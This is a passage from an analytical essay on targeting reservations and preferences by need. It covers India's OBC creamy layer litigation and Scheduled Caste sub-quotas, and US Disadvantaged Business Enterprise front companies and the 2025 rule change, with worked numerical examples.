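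A tribunal and the high courts in Madras, Delhi and Kerala sided with the candidates. On 11 March 2026 two Supreme Court judges dismissed the government's appeals. They held that a letter of clarification cannot change the policy it is supposed to explain, and that officials cannot put a family in the creamy layer based on income alone. Pay was meant to stand in for status only until officials had graded the posts. The judges also cited a parliamentary committee, which had found that the letter caused confusion and that nobody could trace the file it came from.

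The judges preferred status to pay because, in their words, promotion through the government hierarchy "denotes social progression independent of fluctuating salary levels". After decades of raises, a clerk can earn more than the limit without gaining an officer's authority or connections. The government's own rules reflect this by keeping a clerk's child in the quota no matter how much the clerk earns. ThePrint's *SC sets record straight for OBC quota* (2026) explains that the court required the same treatment for children of employees in similar posts at state-owned firms.

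Excluding that child because of the parent's salary was "hostile discrimination", which in Indian law means treating people in the same position differently without a valid reason. The Constitution allows the state to classify people if the classes really differ and the difference is rationally connected to the purpose of the rule. Working for a ministry really does differ from working for a state-owned company, but the difference has little to do with social advancement if the two jobs are of the same rank.

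The government's best argument was that if salaries did not count, the children of highly paid executives could claim to be backward as long as they had little other income, and each would take a post from a poorer OBC candidate. The judges accepted that this kind of error matters. They described the exclusion of the creamy layer as a constitutional imperative that stops advanced families from "siphoning off" the benefit. They added that careless identification also illegally excludes people who deserve the quota.

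The judgment handles wrongful exclusion better than wrongful admission. It is convincing in the case of Ibson Shah, whose parents both had clerical posts. But Babu's father was a senior engineer and might well have matched a Group A official, and the judges declined to examine each candidate's facts. *Parental Salary Alone Can't Decide OBC Creamy Layer Status* (Mittal, 2026) reads the ruling as requiring the government to apply the test without parents' salaries. On that reading, if nobody has graded posts at the company where Arjun's mother works, its managing director's child can use the quota too.

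The obvious remedy is to grade the posts. The government started doing this in October 2017 for the companies it owns, but posts in companies owned by the states and in private firms remained a problem. After the ruling, it asked for two years to finish. It also asked the court to leave past decisions alone and to allow the old method for the 2025 exam, whose results had come out five days before the judgment. In *Union Of India vs Rohith Nathan And Anr Etc*, Justice Narasimha (2026) records the government's warning that applying the ruling to the past could affect more than 669,000 reserved vacancies filled over ten years, 370,000 of them for OBCs.

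On 6 November 2026 the court refused to defer the ruling. It saw "no convincing or reasonable justification" for waiting, according to The New Indian Express' *SC reaffirms stand on OBC creamy layer criteria, says no prospective application* (2026). The court protected completed appointments and other people's seniority, and it gave the government two more months to comply. In March it had ordered extra posts for successful claimants so that nobody would be displaced. IANS's *Parents' salary income cannot determine OBC creamy layer status, reiterates SC* (2026) explains that the ruling applies to the 2025 exam because the government had not finished assigning those candidates to services. But the court set no deadline for grading the posts, so the managing director's child may remain eligible for a long time.

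### Moving the limit

A need proxy can misfire by admitting people who have advanced or by excluding people who have not. If $S$ is the parents' salary and $t$ is the limit above which a child loses the quota, the two error rates are

$$P(S \leq t \mid \text{advanced}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(S > t \mid \text{backward})$$

Raising $t$ can only increase the first rate and reduce the second. For example, suppose 1,000 people apply under a quota, 800 from backward families and 200 from advanced ones. Salaries in each group follow a bell curve, averaging 500,000 rupees (standard deviation 200,000) for the backward families and 1.1 million rupees (standard deviation 300,000) for the advanced ones.

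| Salary limit in rupees | Backward applicants excluded | Advanced applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 247 of 800 | 10 of 200 |
| 800,000 | 53 of 800 | 32 of 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 of 800 | 74 of 200 |

If there are 100 reserved places and the advanced applicants have the best marks, they take 10 places under the lowest limit and 74 under the highest. The lowest limit leaves the most places for backward applicants, but it bars 247 of them from competing. The best limit depends on how bad it is to let an advanced applicant compete compared with barring a backward one, which can't be determined from the salary figures.

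An official who also knows each parent's post can reduce both errors, keeping the children of long-serving clerks eligible and excluding those of managers on modest pay. This is the practical case for the 1993 approach, and it is why the missing grades matter so much. Without them the government had only salary to go on, and the court has now told it not to rely on that.

Status is still an imperfect proxy. Under the 2004 letter, a father who enters government service in Group B and reaches Group A by 40 puts his children in the creamy layer, but a father who starts as a clerk and reaches Group A by the same age does not. That may be reasonable, since the clerk's family has had less time to benefit, but by then both men hold posts of the same rank. The test also uses the parents' status and not the candidate's own, so someone who is already a Group A officer can use the quota to try for a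 better service. A senior official's children do stay excluded after the official retires, which closes one loophole.

Because the income test does not count farm income, a family with both a shop and some land has a reason to report part of the shop's profits as farm income. Salaries are harder to disguise, which is one argument for counting them, but they would then have to count for ministry clerks too. That would treat Meena and Arjun equally by excluding both. The "hostile discrimination" finding alone would not rule this out, because it requires equal treatment but does not determine where the line should fall. To decide where to draw it, the judges relied on the memorandum's emphasis on status.

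### Should the Scheduled Castes have a creamy layer?

The 1993 test applies only to OBCs. In *State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed states to divide the Scheduled Castes quota among smaller groups, and some judges also recommended excluding better-off members. Justice B. R. Gavai argued that when a few members are far more advanced than the rest, unequal treatment is justified and real equality requires it. Justice Pankaj Mithal wrote that the better-off take most of the reserved places and leave the most backward with nothing.

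In *Can creamy layer in the Dalit quota be justified?*, the economist Sukhadeo Thorat asks whether the judges had data for this. In 2022, about 89 per cent of the central government's Scheduled Caste employees worked in Groups C and D. In a national survey for 2022–23, 22 per cent of Scheduled Caste government employees came from the highest of three household income bands and 41.4 per cent from the lowest. Thorat concludes that reservations mostly help people who are poor or have little schooling.

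These figures are evidence against the broad claim that the better-off take most of the places. They are weaker evidence about who gets the most valuable ones. Most government jobs are junior, so the children of officials could hold nearly all the reserved Group A posts without changing the overall percentages much. Household income is also an awkward measure here, because the survey records it after the employee has started earning a government salary.

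Thorat also argues that people discriminate against Dalits because of their caste, whatever they earn. He cites studies that found discrimination in hiring, in renting homes in cities and in buying from Dalit-owned businesses. Many of the students, officials and entrepreneurs who reported it were the second generation in their families to benefit from reservations. Thorat would accept a means test for subsidised loans and similar help, but not for reserved jobs and places. He also thinks successful Dalits help others follow them, and that excluding their families would weaken this effect.

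The government also opposes a creamy layer for Scheduled Castes and Tribes. In August 2026 it filed an affidavit in answer to two petitions. One petitioner wants poorer candidates to have priority within every reserved category. The Pioneer's *Creamy layer principle not applicable to quotas for SCs, STs* (2026) reports that the other wants to exclude the children of people who have held senior government posts. Roy's *Centre opposes income-based quota within reserved categories* quotes the government's reply that the creamy layer discussion in *Indra Sawhney* was "confined to OBCs only". The government added that only Parliament can change the lists of Scheduled Castes and Tribes, and that any preference based on income would first need a full study of who benefits now.

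The point about the lists doesn't answer the second petition well, because a caste can stay on the list while some of its members lose the right to a reserved post. The affidavit also fits poorly with the government's position in the *Rohith Nathan* case. ANI's *Centre Opposes Income-Based Quota Benefits Within Reserved Categories in SC* (2026) summarises the government's argument that discrimination against all three categories, OBCs included, comes from historical and social disadvantage, not economic conditions. Yet the government had spent years defending the use of salary alone to decide which OBC families had advanced.

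Thorat and Gavai partly disagree about what a reserved place is for. If it protects candidates from employers and teachers who look down on their caste, a Dalit official's daughter needs it as much as anyone, and her father's income is a poor proxy for her need. If it makes up for poverty and bad schooling, she needs it much less than a sweeper's son does. Evidence that stigma persists supports keeping some protection for her, but it does not show that she should have priority over him for the same place. Excluding her helps him only if he can meet the minimum standard for the place, since otherwise it may stay empty.

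OBC families face social prejudice too, so the categories may differ only in degree. A status test like the one in the 1993 memorandum would suit the Scheduled Castes better than an income limit, but even a Group A post does not protect a Dalit family from discrimination. The claim about capture is easier to check, because the government could count how many reserved Group A posts and reserved places at the leading colleges go to the children of Group A officials.

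## Dividing a group that is unequal inside: India's sub-quotas

In 2017 India's central government appointed a commission under G. Rohini, a former chief justice of the Delhi High Court, to find out how evenly the OBC quota was reaching the castes on the central list. The next year the commission analysed more than 130,000 government jobs and college admissions under the quota. Mukherjee, in *Rohini Commission decoded*, reports that a quarter of the castes had received 97 per cent of these places, and that ten communities had received a quarter of the places. Of about 2,600 communities on the list, 983 had received none and another 994 had shared 2.68 per cent. The Wire names Yadavs, Kurmis and Jats among the castes that gained most.

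The creamy layer test can't prevent this kind of capture, because it is based on a family's position regardless of caste. Officials could exclude every advanced family and still give nearly all the places to a few castes. The usual remedy is sub-classification, which divides the group into smaller groups and gives each its own share of the quota.

### What the Rohini figures leave open

The commission knew how many places each caste had received but not how many people belonged to it. A fair comparison needs both:

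$$R = \frac{\text{caste's share of the places}}{\text{caste's share of the group's population}}$$

A caste with $R=1$ gets places in proportion to its size. If the castes that received 97 per cent of the places make up 90 per cent of OBCs, their combined $R$ is about 1.08, so they have hardly captured the quota. If they make up 40 per cent, their combined $R$ is about 2.4.

The figure of 983 communities with no places is also hard to interpret, because it includes communities of unknown size. If there were 700 million OBCs, roughly what the Mandal Commission's estimate of 52 per cent would imply for 2018, there was one place for every 5,400 people. A community of 2,500 would then have had a 63 per cent chance of receiving none, even if every OBC had been equally likely to get a place. A community of half a million would have been expected to receive 93, so receiving none would be strong evidence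 that something was keeping its members out. People who audit classifiers on small subgroups face the same difficulty.

The commission submitted its final report in July 2023. South First's *Cuts without measurements* (2025) reports that the government had done little with it two years later, and that the commission had asked for better data and not received it. Press accounts of the report said that about 40 communities had received half the benefits and nearly 20 per cent had received none. Those accounts counted nearly 6,000 groups instead of 2,600, so the fall from 37 to 20 per cent in the share receiving none may only reflect a different way of counting castes. Governments still rely on the 1931 census for the size of OBC castes. The 2027 census is due to count them again, which could supply the missing population figures.

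Rajasthan shows how much difference population figures make. A state commission that surveyed OBC families there reported in August 2026. The Mooknayak's *Rajasthan OBC Report Reveals* gives the commission's counts of government employees and families, which are used to calculate the last column.

| Caste | Government employees | Families | Employees per 100 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jat | 181,792 | 1,518,000 | 12.0 |
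| Badhai and Jangid | 32,561 | 412,000 | 7.9 |
| Mali and Saini | 42,912 | 584,000 | 7.3 |
| Kumhar and Kumawat | 40,782 | 611,000 | 6.7 |
| Gurjar | 44,475 | 670,000 | 6.6 |

Jats have four times as many government employees as Gurjars but less than twice as many per family. They are still well ahead of every other large caste. Schooling and poverty don't seem to explain all of that lead, since the Badhai and Jangid, traditionally carpenters, are about as literate as Jats and about as likely to live below the poverty line. The figures are limited because they cover everyone in government service, including people who got in without the quota.

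### *Chinnaiah* and the single list

Some states had divided their quotas long before the Rohini Commission. OBC sub-quotas have been lawful since *Indra Sawhney*, while sub-quotas for the Scheduled Castes were the subject of a long legal fight. Mukherjee cites a count of 11 states and territories that use OBC sub-quotas. Bihar, for example, reserved 18 per cent of state posts for 113 poorer castes and 12 per cent for 33 others.

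In May 1975 Punjab ordered its departments to offer half of all vacancies reserved for Scheduled Castes to two communities, Balmikis and Mazhabi Sikhs. Andhra Pradesh went further in 2000, after a commission identified castes that had gained little from the quota. It passed a law that sorted its 57 Scheduled Castes into four groups and divided their 15 per cent quota into shares of 1, 7, 6 and 1 per cent.

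Five Supreme Court judges unanimously struck down the Andhra Pradesh law in *E.V.Chinnaiah v. State of Andhra Pradesh and Ors*, with opinions by Hegde, Sinha and Sema (2004). They relied on Article 341 of the Constitution, under which the President lists the Scheduled Castes of each state and only Parliament can then add or remove a caste. In their view, the listed castes "form a class by themselves", so a state that divides them is tampering with the list. They also drew on the debates of the assembly that wrote the Constitution. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting, said the aim was to keep political factors from disturbing the list, and the assembly voted down a proposal to give state legislatures a role. One member, V. I. Muniswami Pillai, said that ministers in some provinces punished whole communities when individuals stood up for their rights.

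Punjab's high court then struck down the state's 1975 order in July 2006. The legislature re-enacted the order as a statute that October, but the high court struck that down too in 2010, and Punjab appealed (Mishra, 2020, *The State Of Punjab vs Davinder Singh*). On 1 August 2024, a seven-judge Supreme Court bench overruled *Chinnaiah* by six votes to one.

### The majority's argument in *Davinder Singh*

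Chandrachud (2024), in *The State of Punjab & Ors. Versus Davinder Singh & Ors*, wrote the leading opinion as chief justice. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The constitutional test for classifying people, a real difference connected to the rule's purpose, also allows a state to divide a single legal class.
2. The President's list identifies which castes can receive the benefits meant for Scheduled Castes. Being on the list does not make the castes alike in other ways.
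3. The listed castes are in fact unequally disadvantaged.
4. Articles 15 and 16 of the Constitution let states make special provision for backward classes, and this power is wide enough to include sub-quotas.
5. A sub-quota adds no caste to the list and removes none, as long as every listed caste can still compete for some of the places. Parliament's power over the list is therefore untouched.

As evidence that the castes are unequal, Chandrachud cites a study of 1,589 villages in Gujarat. In only 12 per cent of them could a Dalit from a lower sub-caste receive water in the home of a Dalit from a higher one. In Andhra Pradesh in 1971, 12.9 per cent of Malas could read, compared with 6.2 per cent of Madigas, a caste whose traditional work was with leather. Justice Gavai, who wrote separately, cites a 2008 report that only four or five of the state's 60 Scheduled Castes had benefited from reservations.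 These findings are good evidence that the castes are unequal, but weaker evidence of how large any sub-quota should be, because the literacy figures are half a century old and the 2008 finding, like the Rohini figures, counts castes without giving their sizes.

The ruling allows states to create sub-quotas but doesn't require them to. A state that wants one must collect data showing that the favoured castes are more backward than the others, and that they have too few government posts because of that backwardness. Anyone affected can challenge the data in court. A state that gave washermen and barbers separate shares would have to show that one caste is worse off than the other, not just that their occupations differ. Castes with similar disadvantages must share a sub-quota, and the state cannot give every caste its own.

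Chandrachud also rules out giving a few castes first claim on every place. If a state did that for three castes out of thirty, those three might fill the whole quota, and the other 27 would gain nothing from being on the list. But a sub-quota of 95 per cent would pass the test, which requires only that the other castes can still compete for something. The demand for data would have to stop a state from going that far, and how well it does so will depend on how closely judges read the figures.

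### Justice Trivedi's dissent

Justice Bela Trivedi agreed that a sub-quota does not strictly add a caste to the list or remove one. But Article 341 also says that no later notification may "vary" the list, and she thought that reserving part of the quota for some castes varies it indirectly by taking that part away from the rest. She found nothing in the Constitution that gives state legislatures the power to divide the quota this way. Articles 15 and 16 allow states to reserve places for the Scheduled Castes, but in her view every listed caste must then have equal access to those places.

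Chandrachud read "vary" as referring only to adding and removing castes. The majority and Trivedi disagreed partly because the majority thought being on the list guarantees a chance to compete for reserved places, while Trivedi thought it guarantees a chance at all of them. The majority's reading fits the purpose of reservations better, because Trivedi's would protect a caste's access to the whole quota even if that caste already filled nearly all of it.

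Her worry about politics is harder to dismiss. State politicians have an obvious reason to favour castes with many voters, and Article 341 was written partly to keep such calculations from influencing the list. Gavai replied that courts can strike down a division that the facts don't support. They can, but Punjab and its opponents litigated over the 2006 statute for most of two decades, and a government could win several elections before a case that long is decided.

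### Sub-quotas since the ruling

Telangana, which was part of Andhra Pradesh until 2014, acted quickly. Its legislature passed a law in March 2025, and The Wire reports that it took effect on 14 April, Ambedkar's birthday. South First's *Historic day for Madigas* shows how the 15 per cent quota is divided.

| Telangana group | Castes | Share of all posts and places |
|---|---|---|
| I, the most backward | 15 | 1% |
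| II | 18 | 9% |
| III | 26 | 5% |

Drishti IAS, a coaching company for civil service candidates, puts Group I at 3.288 per cent of the state's Scheduled Caste population. Group I gets one point of the 15-point quota, or 6.7 per cent of it, which is about twice its share of that population. The state has deliberately set $R$ near 2 for these castes, which seems reasonable for the worst-off as long as enough of them qualify.

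Andhra Pradesh followed with its own new law, also with three groups. The Andhra Pradesh Gazette (2025) sets out a roster, a numbered cycle of posts that sets which group is next in line in each department. The cycle has 200 posts instead of the usual 100, which allows shares of half a percentage point. One post goes to another group in the first hundred and to Group II in the second. Small shares are still a problem in small departments, because an office that hires 20 people a year reaches a group with a 1 per cent share only once every five years.

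These laws are too new to show much about who gets the jobs. Punjab's longer experience is not very encouraging. Its preference for Balmikis and Mazhabi Sikhs ran from 1975 until 2010, apart from about ten weeks in 2006 between the first court ruling and the new statute. Yet the state told the Supreme Court that the two communities, 41.9 per cent of its Scheduled Caste population, still had far less than their share of public jobs. They might have had even fewer without the preference. But a sub-quota does not increase the number of candidates, and departments had to offer the two communities posts only if candidates were available.

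### A full quota that misses most of the group

Suppose a college reserves 100 places for a group made up of two castes, weavers and tanners. Tanners are 40 per cent of the group's population, but a smaller share of them finish school, so they are only 150 of the 1,000 applicants. Marks within each subgroup follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Well-off weavers average 60, other weavers and well-off tanners average 50, and other tanners average 40. The college fills places in order of marks and takes nobody below 50.

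| | Well-off weavers | Other weavers | Well-off tanners | Other tanners | Empty places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 750 | 15 | 135 | |
| One quota | 35 | 63 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One quota, well-off excluded | 0 | 98 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 places kept for tanners | 25 | 35 | 8 | 21 | 11 |
| 40 places kept for tanners, well-off excluded | 0 | 60 | 0 | 21 | 19 |

With one quota, the college fills all 100 places with members of the group and can report complete success, even though tanners get only two places and their $R$ is 0.05. This can happen without anyone cheating or the college knowing who is a tanner.

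Keeping 40 places for tanners raises their number from 2 to 29. It also takes 38 places from weavers, 28 of which would have gone to weavers who are not well off. Caste serves here as a proxy for need and, like parental salary, it misclassifies some people. For example, a poor weaver with 65 marks misses out while a well-off tanner with 51 gets in.

Chandrachud allows two ways to handle the 11 empty places. Under a preference rule like Punjab's, the college offers them to weavers the same year. This fills the places, but it gives a college that prefers weavers a reason to set a high pass mark, since every tanner who fails frees a place. The other rule carries empty places forward for tanners only. This removes that incentive, but next year the college will have 51 places for tanners and, if nothing else changes, again only 29 tanners who qualify. Better schools for tanners would help under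 either rule.

Each new sub-quota also creates a boundary that castes can dispute. In Telangana, a caste's prospects now depend on which of three groups it is in and how strong the other castes in that group are. The commission that advised the state examined more than 8,600 submissions, according to Drishti IAS. Capture can also recur inside a sub-quota, because a few strong castes among the 18 in Group II could take most of its 9 per cent. Dividing the group further would help, but smaller groups are harder to measure and more likely to leave places empty.

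Another drawback is bargaining over the lists. After Rajasthan's survey, which was meant to guide the reservation of seats in local government, the state's Congress party leader said the survey could divide OBCs and accused the ruling party of using it to cut their reservation. Communities can gain or lose many places depending on how a quota is split. The Rohini Commission's consultation paper suggested dividing the 27 per cent OBC quota into 10 per cent for communities that had received no benefit, 10 per cent for those that had received some and 7 per cent for those that had received the most. If the communities that had received no benefit are mostly tiny, this plan would reserve more than a third of the quota for a small fraction of OBCs, and many of those places would probably stay empty.

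### Splitting the group or excluding individuals

A creamy layer rule, which excludes the well-off, stops better-off families from taking the benefit but does almost nothing for a caste whose ordinary members are behind those of the other castes. In the example, the rule frees 36 places, but 35 go to other weavers and only one goes to a tanner.

A sub-quota has the opposite weakness, because better-off members of the subgroup can take a disproportionate share of its places. Well-off tanners are a tenth of the tanner applicants but take 8 of the 29 places tanners receive. Adding a rule that excludes them removes those eight but admits no more tanners from poorer families, because all the poorer tanners who passed already had places. The exclusion would have helped if more poorer tanners had passed than there were places. Nath (2024), in *The State of Punjab & Ors. Versus Davinder Singh & Ors*,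 favoured both sub-quotas and exclusion of the better-off for the Scheduled Castes, as did three other judges in the majority. Supreme Court Observer's *Sub-Classification Within Reserved Categories* notes that Chandrachud did not mention exclusion.

A state could find out which remedy it needs by comparing families of similar rank in different castes. In the example, 8.4 per cent of ordinary weavers get a place under the single quota and fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary tanners do, so the gap between the castes would remain under any income limit. If the two rates were close, the state could leave the group undivided and exclude the well-off.

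Neither remedy deals with the quality of what people receive. The 2008 report on Andhra Pradesh found that most Scheduled Castes there had entered government service only as sweepers and in similar jobs. Those jobs would count as successes if only the number of posts were measured. Chandrachud therefore requires states to judge a caste's representation by whether it has posts at every level, including those with authority, rather than by its number of employees alone. A sub-quota that covers all grades together could still give one caste the senior posts and another the sweeping jobs.

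## Front companies and presumed disadvantage in United States public contracting

Unlike a person hired for a reserved job, a firm that wins a reserved contract can pass the work and most of the money to someone else. This has long been a problem for the Disadvantaged Business Enterprise (DBE) programme, which since 1983 has directed part of the United States' federal transport money to small firms with disadvantaged owners. Until October 2025, the programme presumed that women and members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged, while other owners had to prove it.

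### How the goals work

The national goal is to spend 10 per cent of federal highway money with firms that "socially and economically disadvantaged individuals" own and control. The government treats that figure as an aspiration, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky noted in *Mid-America Milling Company, LLC v. United States Department of Transportation* (2024). Each state works out its own goal, starting from the firms available to it:

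$$\text{starting figure} = \frac{\text{certified firms ready to do the work}}{\text{all firms ready to do the work}}$$

A state must first try measures open to every small firm, such as offering contracts small enough for them to handle. If those won't be enough, it sets goals for the share of work that certified firms receive on individual projects. A main contractor bidding for a $10 million road with a 10 per cent goal must give certified firms $1 million of the work or document a good-faith effort to do so. The rules forbid outright quotas.

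To get a certificate, a firm must be small and at least 51 per cent owned by disadvantaged people. These owners must have made a real investment in the business and must actually run it. Each owner's personal wealth must also be below a cap, which was just over 2 million dollars in 2025, excluding their home, retirement savings and stake in the firm. The cap excludes wealthier members of disadvantaged groups, much as India's creamy layer test does.

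Disadvantage had two parts. Social disadvantage meant having faced racial or ethnic prejudice or cultural bias, and economic disadvantage meant that this had made it harder to compete in business. The law presumed both for women and for Black, Hispanic, Native American, Asian-Pacific and Subcontinent Asian Americans, but a certifying agency could rebut the presumption with evidence. A white man could also qualify if he showed that he was more likely than not disadvantaged. Membership of a listed group therefore served as a proxy for need, with the wealth cap as a check on it.

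### How a front meets the goal

A front company is one that a disadvantaged person owns on paper while someone else controls it. In a pass-through, the certified firm may be genuine, but it lends its name to a job it does not do. The money moves in much the same way in both. Suppose a road project has a goal of a million dollars for certified firms:

1. The main contractor awards a million-dollar guardrail subcontract to Firm A, which has a certificate.
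2. Firm A's owner signs it, but Firm B, which has no certificate, hires the crew, buys the steel and puts up the guardrail.
3. The main contractor pays Firm A a million dollars. Firm A keeps 30,000 and sends the other 970,000 to Firm B.
4. Firm B spends 850,000 on the job and keeps 120,000 as profit.
5. The state records a million dollars of DBE participation and marks the goal as met.

Using the value of contracts signed as a proxy for benefit overstates what Firm A received by a factor of 33. Firm A's staff also gain no experience that would help them win the next job on their own.

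In Pennsylvania, an arrangement like this lasted for more than 15 years. Schuylkill Products made concrete bridge beams, and its subsidiary CDS Engineers installed them. Neither could get a certificate, but Marikina, a small Connecticut company whose owner, Romeo Cruz, was born in the Philippines, had one. Schuylkill's people found the subcontracts, prepared the bids in Marikina's name and did the work. They carried Marikina business cards, used its signature stamp and covered the logos on their own vehicles with Marikina's. Marikina kept a small fixed fee from the main contractors' payments and passed the rest to Schuylkill and CDS. About $136 million in contracts went through Marikina. Cruz and one of Schuylkill's two owners pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the other owner, Joseph Nagle, in 2012.

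In *United States v. Nagle* (2015), a federal appeals court had to calculate the loss from the fraud because the recommended sentence depends on it. The court subtracted the market value of the work from the price of the contracts. By that measure, a front that builds sound bridges at a fair price causes almost no loss. Another appeals court, in *United States v. Maxwell* (2009), had counted the full value of the diverted contracts. The state was trying both to buy bridges and to build up disadvantaged firms. The *Nagle* measure suits only the first aim, and the state got very little of the second for its 136 million dollars. Genuine certified firms also lost work, because a main contractor who had met the goal with Marikina had no reason to call them.

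### The commercially useful function test

The programme's main defence against front companies is a rule that a state may count a firm's work only if the firm performs a "commercially useful function". The firm must be responsible for the work and must carry out, manage and supervise it. If the job involves materials, the firm must also negotiate the price, choose the quality and quantity, place the order and pay. A firm does not qualify if its only role is to pass money along. If a firm does less than 30 per cent of its contract with its own workforce, the state must presume that it performs no commercially useful function, although the firm can present evidence to the contrary.

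Firm A would fail the useful function rule at once, and the state would have to count zero. But the rule works only if someone notices the violation. States must check contract records, monitor the work site, and confirm in writing that they did both. An inspector who visited one of Schuylkill's sites would have seen Marikina's name on the trucks. The rule was in force throughout those 15 years and did not stop even a firm that did none of its own work.

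The test also lets a lot of money pass through certified firms legally. Suppose Firm A, which is certified, does 350,000 dollars of installation with its own crew and buys 650,000 dollars of steel from Firm B. The state can count the full million, because the value of a construction job includes materials the certified firm buys, unless they come from the main contractor or its affiliate. This isn't fraud, because Firm A is doing real work. But most of the counted money still goes to Firm B, and the test does not depend on who made the profit.

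South Africa's law does ask. Its Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Act gives firms ratings that help them win government business, and an amendment passed in 2013 made it a crime to knowingly engage in a "fronting practice". The definition covers any arrangement that undermines or frustrates the Act's objectives, directly or indirectly. It then lists examples:

- A firm appoints black people but discourages or prevents them from taking a substantial part in its core business.
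- The economic benefits of its rating do not reach black people in the proportions its legal documents promise.
- It gives a black person a position to improve its rating but withholds the rewards that would normally come with it.
- It makes an agreement with another enterprise to improve its rating, but the terms weren't fairly negotiated, limit whom the enterprise can trade with, or leave it without the resources to keep operating.

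Several of these would have caught Marikina. A prosecutor could point to its small fee without having to prove who supervised the concrete. The American test is more specific, because an inspector can find out whose crew is on site. "Undermines or frustrates" is much vaguer, and this matters because an honest investor might struggle to know in advance which deals it covers, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

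A state could combine the two approaches by recording how much a certified firm keeps after paying uncertified ones. Firm A keeps 3 per cent in the pass-through and 35 per cent when it does the installation. Inspectors could use a low figure to decide which records to read first, but it wouldn't prove fraud, since firms in some trades spend most of their money on materials.

### Which groups belong on the list

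Contracting programmes also have to justify their choice of groups. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Richmond, Virginia, that required main contractors to subcontract at least 30 per cent of a contract's value to minority-owned firms. The rule covered Black, Spanish-speaking, "Oriental", Indian, Eskimo and Aleut owners. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor found no evidence of past discrimination in Richmond's construction industry against any of these groups except Black people, and very little relevant evidence even for them. She doubted that the city had ever had an Aleut or Eskimo citizen. The list made her suspect that the city was not really trying to remedy discrimination. The rule also let a successful minority entrepreneur from anywhere in the country claim the preference, so outsiders could easily capture its benefits.

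The city had pointed out that its population was half Black while minority firms received less than 1 per cent of its main contracts. O'Connor replied that the share of contracts going to minority firms should be compared with their share of qualified firms. The DBE formula uses that comparison. But discrimination can also keep people from starting firms, which reduces the number of qualified minority firms and lowers the target.

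*Croson* applied to cities and states. *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995) extended strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, to racial preferences in federal programmes. The government must have a compelling reason for using race and must tailor the programme narrowly to that reason. Adarand had offered the lowest price for a guardrail job in Colorado, but the main contractor chose a certified firm because the government paid a bonus for doing so.

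A list of groups also needs a rule for who belongs to each one. Ralph Taylor, who owned Orion Insurance Group in Washington State, had lived as a white man until a DNA test estimated that he was 90 per cent European, 6 per cent Indigenous American and 4 per cent sub-Saharan African. He applied for certification as a minority owner, and the state agency eventually accepted him for its own programme but refused him for the federal one. The federal definition of Black Americans covered people "having origins in any of the Black racial groups of Africa", which arguably included Taylor. In 2018 an appeals court upheld the refusal in *Orion Insurance Group v. Washington's Office of Minority & Women's Business Enterprises*. The agency could consider whether he had lived as a member of the group and whether others saw him as one, and there was little evidence of either. This test is sensible if the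 purpose is to help people who have faced prejudice, but his application form had not stated it as part of the definition.

In *Mid-America Milling*, two companies that bid for road work in Kentucky and Indiana made these arguments against the DBE programme itself. They complained that they had lost jobs to certified firms even when their own bids were lower. One said it had lost at least 82 contracts in Indiana since January 2022. In September 2024 the judge temporarily barred the government from requiring the use of the presumptions on contracts the two companies bid for. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOT Interim Final Rule on DBE Program* (2025), the judge found that general discrimination in society did not justify the presumptions, that the government lacked adequate evidence of intentional discrimination against each listed group, and that the programme had no "logical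 end point". The presumption for women also failed for lack of evidence.

The complaint about the list is strong. In 2021 another appeals court, reviewing a similar list in *Vitolo v. Guzman*, observed that it favoured Pakistanis but not Afghans, a distinction that is hard to justify for American road building. The complaint is weaker as an argument against using any presumption at all. For example, evidence that contractors in a state avoid Black-owned firms would support a presumption for those firms there, even if the rest of the list had to be dropped.

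### The October 2025 rule

The new administration stopped defending the presumptions. On 3 October 2025 it issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The rule, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Disadvantaged Business Enterprise Program and Disadvantaged Business Enterprise in Airport Concessions Program* (2025), removed race and sex from the definition of disadvantage and ordered states to re-evaluate every certified firm. Until a state finished, it could not set contract goals or count any DBE work towards them.

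Every owner now has to write a personal narrative describing specific hardships, barriers and lost opportunities in education, employment or business, and the extent of the economic harm these caused. The owner must show that they are worse off than similar people who did not face those obstacles, and attach a statement of net worth. Texas also asked for a complete personal tax return, according to TxDOT's *DBE Interim Final Ruling (IFR) update* (2026).

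One difficulty is how to treat an owner whose hardship was racial discrimination. In its explanation, the department accepts that a contract might redress "actual previous discrimination suffered by the awardee" if there is clear individual evidence. Yet certifiers may not base a decision even partly on race. A Black owner whom a bank turned down because she is Black can describe the refusal and how it harmed her, but it's less clear how much weight a certifier can give to the bank's reason.

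The department expected 41,000 firms to submit narratives, at 20 hours and about 2,240 dollars per firm, or 91.9 million dollars in total. It allowed agencies two hours to review each application and notify other jurisdictions. It also acknowledged that the extra work might deter some eligible firms, especially those with little administrative or legal help.

### What happened in 2026

In Michigan, the drop in firms submitting documents was much larger than the 10 per cent the department had assumed. MDOT (2026), the state's transportation department, reports that 159 of its 284 in-state firms sent a narrative, 109 did not respond, 14 moved to a programme for small businesses in general, and two withdrew. So 44 per cent dropped out before anyone judged their claims, even though the state ran weekly workshops to help.

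Arizona had about 1,225 certified firms before the rule. AZBEX reported in *Deadline Set for DBE Reevaluation* that only 277 had regained certification a few weeks before the 30 June deadline, though reviews were still going on. The Equity in Infrastructure Project's *DBE Reevaluations Tracker* (2026) lists Illinois and Michigan as finished by the spring, while Washington, DC, was aiming for October.

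The goals fell along with the number of certified firms, because the formula counts those firms in its numerator. Michigan cut its overall highway goal from 8.32 to 5.5 per cent. Minnesota's transportation department proposed lowering its highway goal from 15.3 to 6.2 per cent and its transit goal from 8.7 to 2.8 per cent (*Office of Civil Rights News*, 2026). If a state makes certificates harder to get, its target shrinks, and it can report success while spending far less on the firms the programme was meant to help. Anyone writing a group-targeted objective should be wary of a target that depends on how many people have managed to register.

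Courts had dismissed some earlier challenges because it was "pure speculation" that ending the presumption would reduce the number of certified firms, since owners who had relied on it might prove their disadvantage individually. The number has now fallen, so this is no longer speculation, at least while a new system is starting up. But we cannot tell from Michigan's figures how many of the missing owners were never disadvantaged, how many were disadvantaged but could not spare the time, and how many no longer wanted the work.

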